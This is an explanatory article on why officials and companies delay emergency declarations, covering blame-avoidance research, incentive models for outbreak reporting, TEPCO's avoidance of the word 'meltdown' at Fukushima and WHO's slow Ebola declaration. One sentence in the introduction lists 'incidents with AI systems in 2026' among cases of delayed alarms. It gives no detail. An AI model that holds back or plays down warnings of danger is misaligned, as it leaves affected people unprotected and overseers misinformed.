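# Why Officials Postpone Declaring Emergencies: Political and Economic Motives for Delay

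## What counts as postponing an emergency, and how can a motive be shown?

An emergency declaration is a formal act in which an authorised person or body calls a situation an emergency, releasing powers, money or an official warning. Presidents, provincial governors and the head of the World Health Organization can all make one. Some declarations come within hours of the first sign of danger, while others come after officials, or the company responsible, have known a good deal for weeks or years. Researchers and public inquiries have proposed several reasons for the delay, including fear of economic loss or blame, concern for wartime morale, and worry about a career. In documented cases from the 1918 influenza to incidents with AI systems in 2026, the motive is often hard to show because an official who keeps quiet to protect a career looks, from outside, much like one who keeps quiet because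 the facts are unclear.

### Five moments

The claim that officials delayed is too vague to test until someone specifies which step they delayed. At a failing dam, for example, a keeper might notice muddy water seeping out at the foot (first signal). Engineers at the company that owns the dam then conclude that the wall is giving way (recognition inside the organisation), the company tells the town below (public acknowledgement), the governor declares an emergency (formal declaration), and people leave (protective action). Any one of these steps can come late while the rest are on time, and the order can change. People may flee before anyone in authority has admitted anything, or a governor may declare an emergency while the owner still insists that the wall is sound.

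A formal declaration has legal effects that an acknowledgement lacks. *検証結果報告書* ("Report on the Results of Verification"), by 田中, 佐々木 and 長﨑 (Tanaka, Sasaki and Nagasaki, 2016), describes, for example, how Japan's law on nuclear disasters worked in 2011. The head of a nuclear plant had to notify the government and local authorities when any event on a fixed list occurred. Each such event is a trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges someone to report, convene or declare. If the minister agreed that an emergency existed, the prime minister declared it, announced the area affected, issued evacuation instructions and took charge of a headquarters that coordinated the response. In other systems, a declaration also frees disaster money that a minister or governor could not otherwise spend. A declaration can be hard to take back. The one that Japan's prime minister made on 11 March 2011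 was still in force in June 2016.

An official who declares an emergency takes a personal risk. Resodihardjo (2023) points out in *Blame Games* that people often fail to recognise an event as a crisis at first and have to agree that it is one. The search for culprits starts only once they do. A declaration more or less settles the question, and the official who made it may end up being blamed. Kuipers and Brändström, in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, list power, reputation and career among the things at stake. Officials therefore have a reason to wait, and political scientists call this kind of conduct blame avoidance. But having that reason does not show that an official waited because of it.

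### When does the clock start?

Delay is the time between when officials had enough information to act and when they acknowledged the danger or declared an emergency. The acknowledgment or declaration is usually easy to date. Most disputes are about when officials had enough information, largely because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. After a dam fails, for example, muddy water seen a week earlier looks like an obvious clue, although at the time it was one of many oddities in the log, most of which came to nothing.

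To judge a delay, an investigator has to reconstruct the information that specific officials had on a given day, including the reassuring readings and false alarms, and ask what a competent person would have done with it. This is laborious, but it is much easier if a trigger was written down beforehand, because the question becomes when somebody knew that the condition had been met.

Delay in this sense is only a length of time, and three other explanations should be considered before anyone attributes it to a motive. Officials may have had the data but been honestly uncertain, because it supported more than one reading. Instruments or reporting lines may have failed, so that the information never reached anyone who could use it. Or authority may have been unclear, so that people who knew of the danger did not know who could announce it or whose consent they needed.

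More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a bad motive can also be present. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors in March 2011. In TEPCO's *事故当初における当社の公表/通報内容、および官邸・政府の公表内容* (2012), a timeline of early announcements, the company's own reform staff sorted its failures into three categories: getting the facts wrong, lacking the will to publish quickly, and losing time coordinating with outside bodies. They classified as lack of will a delay of about 54 minutes between telling the government about the power loss and telling the press.

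The explanations predict different evidence. Officials who are honestly uncertain should be about as hesitant in private as in public, and should say more as the data improve. If detection failed, internal records should contain no trace of the danger. If authority was unclear, the records will tend to show people asking for permission. If officials had a motive for silence, they should sound more certain in private than in public, and the records should contain instructions about wording and, with luck, a stated reason for them.

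### What evidence of motive is worth

Documents, recordings and computer logs made at the time deserve the most weight, because they were produced before anyone knew how things would turn out or what an inquiry would ask. Their great weakness is that people avoid writing down the instructions that matter most. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that TEPCO's managers passed important messages by telephone during the accident, so a missing memo proves little either way.

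Sworn testimony comes next. A witness under oath can be punished for lying and usually faces hostile questioning, but memories fade, and the witness may still be protecting their own interests.

The findings of inquiries rank third because their conclusions about motive are inferences from documents and testimony, which it is better to weigh directly where they are available. It also matters who appointed the investigators. Kuipers and Brändström cite a comparison of 15 crises in which governing politicians tried to keep inquiries out of the legislature, and most inquiries went to expert committees or senior lawyers. Those committees still criticised governments sharply, but they tended to find regulatory, managerial and cultural faults, and they ended fewer political careers.

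Statistical patterns are useful for showing that officials generally report later when they have more to lose, but they cannot show why a particular official waited. Accusations made afterward are the weakest evidence, because the accusers know the outcome and often have something to gain. The same is true of some confessions, particularly those that blame a predecessor.

The ranking is a default. A clear account from a witness who was in the room can beat an ambiguous memo.

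### Fukushima and the word "meltdown"

For about two months after the tsunami, TEPCO told the public that the reactor cores had suffered "damage" and would not confirm that they had melted. The timing of the five moments below comes from Tanaka and colleagues' chronology.

| Moment | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|
| First signal | 11 March, 15:42: plant staff judge that five reactors have lost all alternating-current power |
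| Recognition inside TEPCO | 12 March, early morning: staff see that reactor 1's core may be damaged. 14 March, from about 05:00: readings pass TEPCO's threshold for "core melt" |
| Public acknowledgement | 12 to 14 March: managers concede that melting is possible. 15 May (reactor 1) and 24 May (reactors 2 and 3): TEPCO says that it happened |
| Formal declaration | 11 March, 19:03 |
| Protective action | 11 March, 20:50: Fukushima Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km. 21:23: the national government orders it within 3 km. 12 March, 18:25: within 20 km |

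Although the acknowledgement of a meltdown was late, the emergency declaration was not. Plant staff reported at 16:45 on the first day that they could not confirm the flow of emergency cooling water, which was itself grounds for a declaration, and the prime minister declared the emergency on that basis. The evacuation zone had reached 20 kilometres before anyone had a reading that could establish melting. Tanaka and colleagues judged that leaving out the word "meltdown" made almost no difference to the national government's evacuation orders, because TEPCO did send the regulator its estimates of core damage and any nuclear engineer could interpret them. Towns and prefectures received the same percentages but probably could not interpret them. A technical committee of Niigata Prefecture, reviewing the accident in 2020, was more critical of TEPCO's public statements as a whole. It concluded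 that they played the accident down and hindered residents from protecting themselves quickly, partly because they described the venting of a reactor without mentioning that radioactive material would escape.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as enough information. Reactor fuel consists of pellets sealed in metal tubes. If every tube burst but no pellet melted, at most about 2% of the radioactive gas in the fuel would escape, so a larger release points to melting pellets. TEPCO had set its threshold for "core melt" at 5%. The radiation monitors had lost power in the tsunami and gave their first readings on 14 March. Staff used these to estimate damage of 55% in reactor 1 and 25%, later corrected to 30%, in reactor 3. Counted from that morning, the delay was 62 days for reactor 1 and 71 for reactor 3.

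If "enough information" means a reasonably firm picture of the core, the delay arguably began much later, around 10 May, when workers checked reactor 1's water gauge and found that the true level was lower than the gauge had shown. TEPCO published its analysis five days later.

Counting the delay from 12 March would be plainly unfair. According to the May analysis, most of reactor 1's fuel was at the bottom of its vessel by 06:50 that day, but nobody had the readings to establish that at the time. Tanaka and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to identify melting before the monitors worked. They were undecided about the weeks after that. They wrote that waiting for fuller data was defensible but that TEPCO could arguably have admitted the melting sooner, and they declined to rule because any ruling would rest on hindsight.

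TEPCO attributed its statements to honest uncertainty. Its 2012 accident report, which Niigata Prefecture quotes, described a policy of giving the press established facts and avoiding speculation. This explanation has some merit, since nobody could see into the reactors and "core melt" had no agreed scientific definition. But it doesn't explain well why TEPCO's admissions weakened as the evidence grew stronger. On 12 March, with no radiation readings from inside the containment, a TEPCO executive told reporters that the core might have melted. On 8 April, with readings far above the company's own threshold, TEPCO told them that melting of the pellets was unlikely, though the company could not be definite.

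The best evidence of a motive comes from the evening of 14 March. At 19:54 a senior engineer at headquarters said in a recorded video meeting that reactors 1 and 3 were melting. At 20:40 the vice-president, Sakae Muto, began a press conference. Television footage shows a company official handing Muto a note and whispering, "The Prime Minister's Office says never to use this word, never," as translated in Fox News' *Utility head blamed for late mention of Fukushima meltdown*. The official later told investigators that the order came directly from TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu. With the instruction on tape and a witness to its source, the evidence that Shimizu told Muto to avoid the word is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets.

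It is less certain whether the prime minister's office had asked for it. TEPCO commissioned the 2016 panel, which interviewed no government officials and never found the note. Shimizu was questioned several times but could not recall clearly. The panel inferred pressure from circumstantial evidence, some of it fairly strong. In another recorded meeting, on the morning of 14 March, a headquarters employee said that the prime minister's office and the regulator had stopped all press information about a pressure rise in reactor 3 and had told the company to hold back as well. That is good evidence of government control over announcements, but it concerns a different announcement. Yukio Edano, who had been chief cabinet secretary in 2011, denied that he or the prime minister had made any such request about "meltdown" and, as AP reported, called the panel's timing suspicious with an election a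 month away. Edano had an obvious interest in denying it, though that does not show the denial was false.

A joint inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata reached a different conclusion in 2018. According to Niigata Prefecture's summary, the prime minister's office had pressed Shimizu hard to share information, and Shimizu then decided alone to ban the word. Some members of the inquiry doubted the testimony behind this finding.

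The two inquiries also disagree about why the plant's staff sent the damage percentages to the authorities without writing "core melt" beside them. The 2016 panel thought they had left the words out because an unwritten warning had spread through the company by 13 March. The joint inquiry, which surveyed about 4,200 employees, blamed mainly ignorance, since few of them knew both the 5% threshold and the readings. Computer logs show that staff opened and printed the manual containing the threshold on 11 and 13 March. The logs are better evidence than recollections seven years old, but they cannot show that anyone noticed the line about the threshold. In the recorded meetings, staff often debated whether some event met a legal trigger, but nobody raised the question about the damage figures. Either an agreement to avoid the subject or ignorance of the threshold would explain this.

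Only one document from the time gives a reason for avoiding the term "core melt". On 10 April TEPCO staff circulated a fax recording the industry minister's instruction to say "melting of fuel pellets" instead, because "core melt" made people think of the whole core melting, as in the "China syndrome". This is evidence that the minister wanted to limit alarm, but also that he preferred narrower language, since the approved phrase still referred to melting. The instruction reached the company four weeks after the whisper, and the fax gives the minister's reason only as TEPCO staff recorded it. Investigators have found no document that gives Shimizu's reason.

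CTV News' *Japan utility delay in declaring meltdown was coverup* reports that in June 2016 Naomi Hirose, by then TEPCO's president, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup." Hirose had not led the company in 2011 and was describing his predecessors' conduct. His admission adds nothing to the footage as evidence of what Shimizu meant to achieve.

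## What does an official gain by waiting?

Most officials who delay, like TEPCO's president, leave no explanation. Political scientists and economists have instead worked out what a person in that position stands to gain or lose. Their work suggests who had the most reason to wait and which step would come late as a result.

### Blame weighs more than credit

Research on blame avoidance goes back to the political scientist R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to actual or potential losses than to gains. If a policy moves $100 from one voter to another, the loser will probably remember it longer than the winner. Politicians who expect this may prefer to keep the matter off the agenda,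 pass it to someone else or find a scapegoat. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver added that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate.

Most emergency warnings cause immediate losses, such as cancelled bookings and closed schools, and everyone knows which official is responsible. The benefit is harder to see because it is harm prevented, and no one can identify the people who were spared.

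But negativity bias alone does not predict delay, because silence can also bring blame, often far worse blame, if the danger turns out to be real. An official who dreads that outcome has reason to warn early and often, and much depends on whether the public punishes missed warnings more than false alarms. Officials still have a reason to wait, because the drawbacks of a warning are immediate and nearly certain, while those of silence come later, if at all, and may fall on a successor.

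### How avoiding blame uses up time

Blame requires people to see a harm as avoidable and to see someone as responsible for it, according to Hood, Jennings and Copeland in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*. An official can try to change either perception. Christopher Hood's book on the subject sorts the methods into presentational, agency and policy strategies. *The Blame Game*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, describes presentational strategies as attempts to make the public less aware of government mistakes. In an emergency this usually means reassuring people, which postpones the public acknowledgement and makes it harder, because the official then has more statements to retract.

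Hood and colleagues expected officials to deny a problem for as long as they could, then admit the problem but not responsibility for it, and accept responsibility only as a last resort. They tested this on 106 responses by four heads of government, including Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to personal scandals, and measured blame by hostile press coverage. The responses followed this sequence "to some extent". Of the leaders' actions, only making a personal statement had a systematic effect on the next day's coverage.

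Those scandals concerned sex and money, and a leader generally knows the facts about his own conduct from the start. In an emergency, officials with nothing to hide may go through much the same stages, because the evidence first shows them no problem, then a problem of unknown origin, then one that they caused. A series of changing accounts is therefore poor evidence of motive by itself.

Agency strategies shift responsibility to other people or bodies. In *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) give the example of officials who must decide whether to parole potentially dangerous prisoners and often rely on expert commissions to back them up. In an emergency, a minister might refer the question to a scientific committee or wait for the provincial government to act. The committee may be necessary, but time is lost between recognizing the emergency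 and declaring it, and someone reading the records can easily mistake the delay for a result of unclear authority.

With a policy strategy, officials choose rules and routines that limit their own liability. Hinterleitner and Sager mention laws that raise spending automatically with inflation, so that no politician has to decide on the increase. A fixed trigger for declaring an emergency is arguably the same type of rule. An official who declares because a listed condition was met has made no personal judgement for anyone to attack, so the wish to avoid blame could speed up a declaration. But officials can also delay the first signal by setting the threshold very high or arranging the routine so that nobody orders the test.

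Hinterleitner and Sager's main contribution is to separate what officials do before a problem becomes public from what they do afterwards. They borrow Machiavelli's fox, which recognises traps, and his lion, which frightens off wolves. Officials use anticipatory blame avoidance, the fox's kind, to make an event less likely to become a controversy and to have others in place to share the blame if it does. Reactive blame avoidance, the lion's kind, is the public fight after the controversy begins.

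Most of the delay that matters for safety probably comes from the fox, the official who quietly prepares in advance to avoid blame. This preparation is much harder to detect than a public fight. Fights leave speeches and press coverage that researchers can count, whereas preparation leaves an organisation chart or a reporting rule, perhaps written years earlier by someone else. Preparing this way also makes it harder to claim credit, since a minister who has delegated a decision can't easily do so when it goes well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect to find most of this preparation in crisis-prone fields, where there is little credit to be had. They also stress that officials respond to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the real one, so a government that feels electorally safe may not bother to prepare.

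### Do voters reward precaution?

Officials have more reason to wait if voters don't reward them for preventing harm, and the best-known evidence that voters don't comes from American disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines election results, disaster damage and federal spending for the roughly 3,100 US counties outside Alaska over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings, so neither a county's long-standing party loyalties nor a president's general popularity could produce the result.

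Relief spending won votes. The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in counties where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect. Federal spending followed these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

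Voters were apparently ignoring spending that saved far more than it cost. Counties that received 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1% increase in preparedness nationwide, costing $6.7 million, would have saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. The savings continue in later cycles, though Healy and Malhotra count each cycle's saving as worth about a third less than the one before, because of interest and because levees wear out. Together, the savings come to about $15 per dollar. That figure is well known but uncertain. Given the standard error on the damage estimate, the first-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra concede that the next project would probably save less.

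Researchers who looked into why relief was popular found that voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. Some federal relief requires the president to declare a disaster first, so a president has an electoral reason to declare quickly once a hurricane has flattened a town. The temptation to wait should be strongest when the damage is still invisible or disputed, as it is early in an epidemic.

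Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) later asked voters directly and got a different answer. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only modestly, and respondents rewarded hypothetical governors more for spending on prevention than on relief.

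In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness $48 million. Personal experience of disaster made no systematic difference to people's preferences, but information did. In experiments that varied what respondents learned about the cost and effectiveness of protective measures, support shifted in the expected direction.

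Survey respondents can easily favour prevention because they don't have to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues tried to meet this objection by mentioning to respondents that taxes might rise, and by examining real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures. They suspect that voters don't reward prevention at elections because they seldom hear about it. That would reconcile the two bodies of evidence fairly well, since ballot measures draw voters' attention to prevention and presidential elections mostly do not.

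Officials may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparedness. If officials respond to the threat they perceive, this mistaken belief is enough to cause delay.

None of these researchers studied warnings, so extending their findings from levees to warnings is an inference. Unlike a levee, a warning is something everybody hears about, so voters know about the official's effort, but they still can't see what would have happened without it.

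### When a government reports an outbreak

*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) models a government that has just detected a local outbreak of disease and must decide whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). If it reports the outbreak, other countries immediately restrict trade and travel, at a cost of S₀, and WHO sends medical help, which lowers the probability that the outbreak grows into an epidemic. If it doesn't, it avoids S₀ for now but runs a higher risk of an epidemic.

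Call the cost of an epidemic E, and let p be its probability without help and p′ its probability with help. Silence has an expected cost of p × E. Reporting has an expected cost of S₀ + p′ × E. The government reports when the second is no larger than the first, which rearranges to:

**S₀ ≤ Δp × E, where E = β[(1 − α)y + S₁]**

Here Δp is p − p′, the reduction in risk from reporting. The cost of an epidemic is made up of y, the cost of the deaths it would cause, and S₁, the sanctions that would follow. Laxminarayan and Malani assume that no government could hide an epidemic. The term α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how indifferent the government is to its population, so a government with α = 1 gives the deaths no weight. The term β is the weight the government puts on the future, where 1 would mean that next year matters as much as today. It reduces everything in E but not S₀, because the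 first sanctions arrive immediately.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let S₀ = 2, Δp = 0.1, y = 40 and S₁ = 10. For a government that looks well ahead (β = 0.9) and cares fully about its people (α = 0), an epidemic is a loss of 0.9 × (40 + 10) = 45. Reporting lowers the probability of an epidemic by 0.1, so it is worth 4.5. That is more than the sanction of 2, so the government reports. For a government that is more short-sighted (β = 0.5) and cares less about its people (α = 0.8), the same epidemic is a loss of only 0.5 × (0.2 × 40 + 10) = 9. Reporting is then worth 0.9, which is less than the sanction, so the government conceals the outbreak.

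| Government | β | α | Extra cost of reporting | Benefit of reporting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, caring | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | Reports |
| Short-sighted, caring | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | Reports |
| Far-sighted, indifferent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.62 | Conceals |
| Short-sighted, indifferent | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | Conceals |
| Short-sighted, indifferent, already under suspicion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Reports |

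With these numbers, indifference alone is enough to produce concealment but short-sightedness is not, though other numbers would give other results. More generally, if outside help is useless, Δp is zero and no government reports at any positive price. A country with good hospitals also gains less from foreign help, so wealth can weaken the reason to report. Even the caring government in the table considers only its own residents. A prompt report also protects people abroad, but the condition doesn't include them, so governments will conceal too often from the world's point of view.

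The last row of the table depends on pre-emptive sanctions, the trade or travel losses that a place suffers because others suspect a danger, whether or not it reports one. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, the rest of the world sanctions a silent country with probability λ, the chance that outsiders give to a hidden outbreak. Silence then costs λ × S₀ on average, and reporting adds the remaining (1 − λ) × S₀. If λ is 0.75, suspicion already costs the country 1.5, and reporting adds 0.5. This added cost is less than the benefit of 0.9, so even the short-sighted and indifferent government reports.

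With the numbers above, suspicion (λ) has to pass 0.55 before this government changes its mind. Suppose that outbreaks have a 5% chance of occurring and that the country's doctors would catch four in five. Outsiders who trust the country to report what it finds will then put the chance of a hidden outbreak at about 1%, while those who assume it never reports anything will put it at 5%. General distrust therefore has very little effect, and the pressure has to come from specific evidence, such as sick travellers or leaked hospital memos.

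Strictly speaking, the model has only one decision, so it yields concealment rather than delay. But if the government can reconsider each week while evidence accumulates abroad, λ rises, and at some point silence is no longer the better choice. The government would then report an outbreak it had known about for some time. Hood and colleagues describe this kind of retreat, in which officials admit a problem once they can no longer sustain their denial.

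Even false rumours can push governments to be more open about outbreaks. WHO's office for the Western Pacific checked 40 rumours of avian influenza in early 2004 and found 31 false. Laxminarayan and Malani call such errors a possible "blessing in disguise", because false rumours make silence less attractive and give governments a reason to let inspectors in. They suggest that WHO offer to verify a country's negative results.

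If four countries have outbreak risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and outsiders can't tell them apart, outsiders treat each as having the average risk of 35%. The two safest countries accept an audit to show that their risk is lower. The average for the other two then rises to 55%, so the 40% country also does better with an audit, and only the 70% country still refuses. Laxminarayan and Malani acknowledge that WHO's members may not supply as many inspectors or as much money as the scheme needs.

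### Reasons not to look

A government that fears the consequences of detecting an outbreak can also avoid looking for one. In the model, it chooses how much to spend on surveillance before any outbreak occurs, and that choice depends on what it expects to do with the results. Suppose the short-sighted, indifferent government described earlier has no useful medical resources of its own, and WHO doctors run the laboratory, so it cannot keep a finding secret. Each outbreak they detect brings it a benefit of 0.9 and a sanction of 2. Detection therefore leaves it 1.1 worse off, and it would do best to fund no testing.

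A government that has its own doctors and can keep the results secret still gains from some testing, because it can treat the outbreak quietly. It has reason to avoid testing mainly when the results would be hard to keep secret. This complicates efforts to force disclosure. Laxminarayan and Malani found that if WHO pays for surveillance on condition that it sees the results, a government that would rather not report will generally cut its own surveillance spending. Total surveillance rises only if the subsidy exceeds what the government would have spent without it. Unconditional funding doesn't help much either, because the government spends the money it saves on something else.

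An official who deliberately avoids looking for a problem leaves the same empty records as one who honestly fails to detect it, and the measured delay may be zero. Any evidence of a motive will be in earlier decisions about monitoring, such as a cancelled survey or a budget cut that somebody had argued against.

### What the model omits

The basic version of the model leaves out honest doubt by assuming that a positive test is always right. Laxminarayan and Malani later allow for false alarms. A false alarm still brings sanctions, but medical help has no value because there is no outbreak to stop. If a positive result has a 40% chance of being correct, reporting is worth 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 to the far-sighted, caring government, so it keeps quiet as long as other countries impose the full sanction of 2. With these numbers, even a government with no selfish motive towards its own people would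 report only if the result were at least 44% likely to be correct. Laxminarayan and Malani conclude that health agencies put too much effort into tests that catch every outbreak and too little into tests that avoid false alarms.

Even this version assumes that the government knows how often its tests are wrong, which nobody knows early in a real outbreak. Two competent epidemiologists might put the chance of an outbreak at 20% and 70%, and whether a minister reports or waits will depend on which of them the minister listens to.

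The model also treats a country as one person with a single set of gains and losses. In practice, a doctor tells a hospital director, who tells a local health official, who tells a governor, and each has something different at stake. The far-sighted, caring government in the table comes out 2.5 ahead by reporting, but the local official who has to send the first message may get none of that gain and still lose a promotion, especially where careers depend on pleasing superiors, as they do in China. One such person can delay a report that everyone else in the chain would have wanted. However, a doctor who is legally required to report may risk more by staying silent than the minister does.

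Finally, the model treats S₀ as known. Real officials have to guess how severely other countries will react, and trade losses in past outbreaks have been heavy enough to frighten them. An official who overestimates the reaction will conceal an outbreak that the government would have been better off reporting, even counting only its own interests.

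## Does fear of economic loss delay alarms, and is the fear justified?

In Laxminarayan and Malani's reporting model, a government hides an outbreak when it expects to lose more from reduced trade and travel than it would gain from outside help. Officials seldom put such reasoning in writing. WHO staff came close to doing so in June 2014, when they discussed whether to declare West Africa's Ebola outbreak a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm that WHO's head can raise under the International Health Regulations.

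### WHO and Ebola in 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Guinea had Ebola, but it didn't formally declare an emergency for another 138 days. *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, draws on internal emails and memos from that period. In mid-April, after at least 100 deaths in Guinea, a WHO Ebola expert in Africa wrote to Geneva that the known cases were "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for experienced reinforcements. On 4 June another scientist, Lucien Manga, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the epidemic diseases department at headquarters, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand, who saw a declaration as a last resort, replied the next day that it wouldn't help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved.

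On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to WHO's head, Margaret Chan. They noted that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but wrote that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act." Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, 65 days after Manga's email. By then nearly 1,000 people had died.

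The economic losses that worried WHO's staff would have fallen on others. WHO itself risked losing the cooperation of the affected governments, and its relations with Guinea were already poor. Guinea's health ministry was sharing only confirmed cases and deaths, leaving out suspected ones. Pierre Formenty, a senior Ebola expert at WHO, wrote in a trip report that the ministry did this partly "to reassure expatriates working in the mining industry". Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, its main source of foreign currency. New Saudi travel restrictions before the hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, in October would also have been a political problem for the government of a mostly Muslim country. A Guinean spokesman later denied that officials had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak. Formenty wrote at the time and knew the people involved, but he was guessing at the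 ministry's motive.

WHO denied that any of this affected the timing. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, said in March 2015 that "political considerations did not play a role" and that the documents had been misinterpreted, CTV News reports. In internal talking points, WHO gave a different reason for waiting. Because people constantly crossed the borders between the three affected countries, it wanted to see whether the disease threatened countries without that traffic. That happened only in July, when a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Nigeria. Christopher Stokes of Doctors Without Borders, the medical charity treating many of the patients, found it very strange not to call an epidemic in three countries international. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its own emergency operations centre on 9 July, before the passenger reached Nigeria.

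Harris's denial is hard to accept as it stands, because senior staff had listed diplomatic and economic harm among their reasons for not declaring. WHO also drafted the talking points after the criticism had begun. A narrower denial, about Chan's own reasons, might be true, since the published documents show what advice she received but not why she waited.

Honest uncertainty explains some of the delay. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had died out after a few hundred cases at most, and a CDC specialist who returned from Guinea in May believed that this one had peaked. WHO was also short of staff. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013 and was also dealing with polio and a new respiratory disease, MERS. But its officials sounded more worried in private than in public. A memo to WHO's Africa director on 25 March listed signs that the outbreak was unusual, yet in early April a spokesman,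 Gregory Hartl, told reporters that it was no different from previous ones. Hartl also asked on Twitter whether a critic wanted to "disrupt the economic life of a country, a region" over 130 suspected and confirmed cases.

The uncertainty and the economic fear probably reinforced each other. If an outbreak is likely to end by itself, an official who waits may avoid the economic damage of an alarm altogether. Briand later compared an emergency declaration to signing a "death warrant" for a developing country. An official who believes that will want to be very sure before declaring an emergency, which takes time in a growing epidemic.

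### What the declaration brought

The Ebola alarm was followed by both travel restrictions and aid, although Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola official, argued afterward that it had led people to restrict travel when it should have led them to send help. The United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to West Africa and promised more than a dozen field hospitals, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers.

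In *Provoking Barriers*, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop (2017) recorded whether and when each of WHO's 194 member states restricted trade or travel because of Ebola between March 2014 and January 2015. WHO had advised against general bans, so she counted any border measure as excessive, from visa restrictions to a demand for a medical certificate. Forty-four states imposed one. Only Gambia and Bahrain did so before the declaration. The other 42 began on 9 August or later, and almost half of the 44 imposed their barriers within about two weeks of the declaration.

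States may have imposed barriers in August because the epidemic became frightening that month, not because of the declaration. To test this, Worsnop compared the number of states imposing barriers each day with the number of cases and deaths and the amount of news coverage. With cases held constant, about 1.29 more states a day imposed barriers in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, or roughly 18 more states in all. News coverage predicted new barriers, while cases and deaths did not, but the increase after the declaration remained when she controlled for coverage. Rich countries were no more likely than poor ones to impose barriers in those weeks, which makes it less plausible that worried donor governments had pushed WHO into the declaration and then closed their own borders.

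This is decent evidence that WHO's staff were right to expect travel bans, but it comes from one epidemic and one declaration, and other alarming events happened in the same few days. Two infected American health workers flew home in early August, and Spain had its first case on 7 August. A second wave of barriers began without a new declaration in the week of 12 October, just after a nurse caught Ebola in Texas. Worsnop also counted barriers without estimating what they cost. According to *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*, which draws on interviews and an expert roundtable, the travel industry's own decisions also contributed significantly to the loss of travel.

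Even if the declaration did provoke the bans, delay was not necessarily sensible. Waiting postponed the bans on West Africa by two months, and by then the epidemic was much larger. The delay would have been worthwhile only if the outbreak had ended before WHO had to declare an emergency.

### Unable to report, or unwilling?

WHO's case concerns only one organisation. Whether economic fear delays reports more generally depends on why officials report late. The two usual explanations are a lack of capacity, where officials could not detect or report the danger, and a lack of will, where they could but chose not to.

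Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tested the two explanations against how promptly outbreaks were reported from 1996 to 2014, and found evidence that governments' unwillingness to report, as well as their inability, causes delays. Such data omit the worst concealment, because an outbreak that a government hid successfully was never reported.

A smaller study, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, compared official reports of avian influenza and the 2009 H1N1 influenza with those on ProMED-mail, an email service that circulates news of outbreaks, often from unofficial sources. The lag between the two was associated with both a country's civil liberties and its level of human development. Civil liberties are a rough sign of a government's willingness to report outbreaks, and human development is a rough sign of its ability to do so. But freer countries also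 tend to have better telephones and computers, which the study could not adjust for, so it may overstate the role of openness.

Meningitis in Africa is a better test, because the consequences of reporting changed twice while the disease stayed much the same. After an outbreak among hajj pilgrims in 1987, Saudi Arabia required vaccination, which cost $55, more than many travellers from affected countries could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on pilgrims from countries with endemic meningitis, so a government that reported cases risked trouble for its citizens. In 1996, after another large outbreak, WHO set up a scheme that rewarded reporting by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold.

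In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) followed 54 African countries through both changes. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend, or nearly three countries a year. After the vaccine was offered, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change in trend.

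Twenty-one of the 54 countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are common and nobody would have believed a report of no cases. Reporting fell much less there than outside the belt. Laxminarayan and colleagues infer that countries with a history of small outbreaks stopped reporting because they could get away with it, as the reporting model predicts when outsiders have little reason to be suspicious.

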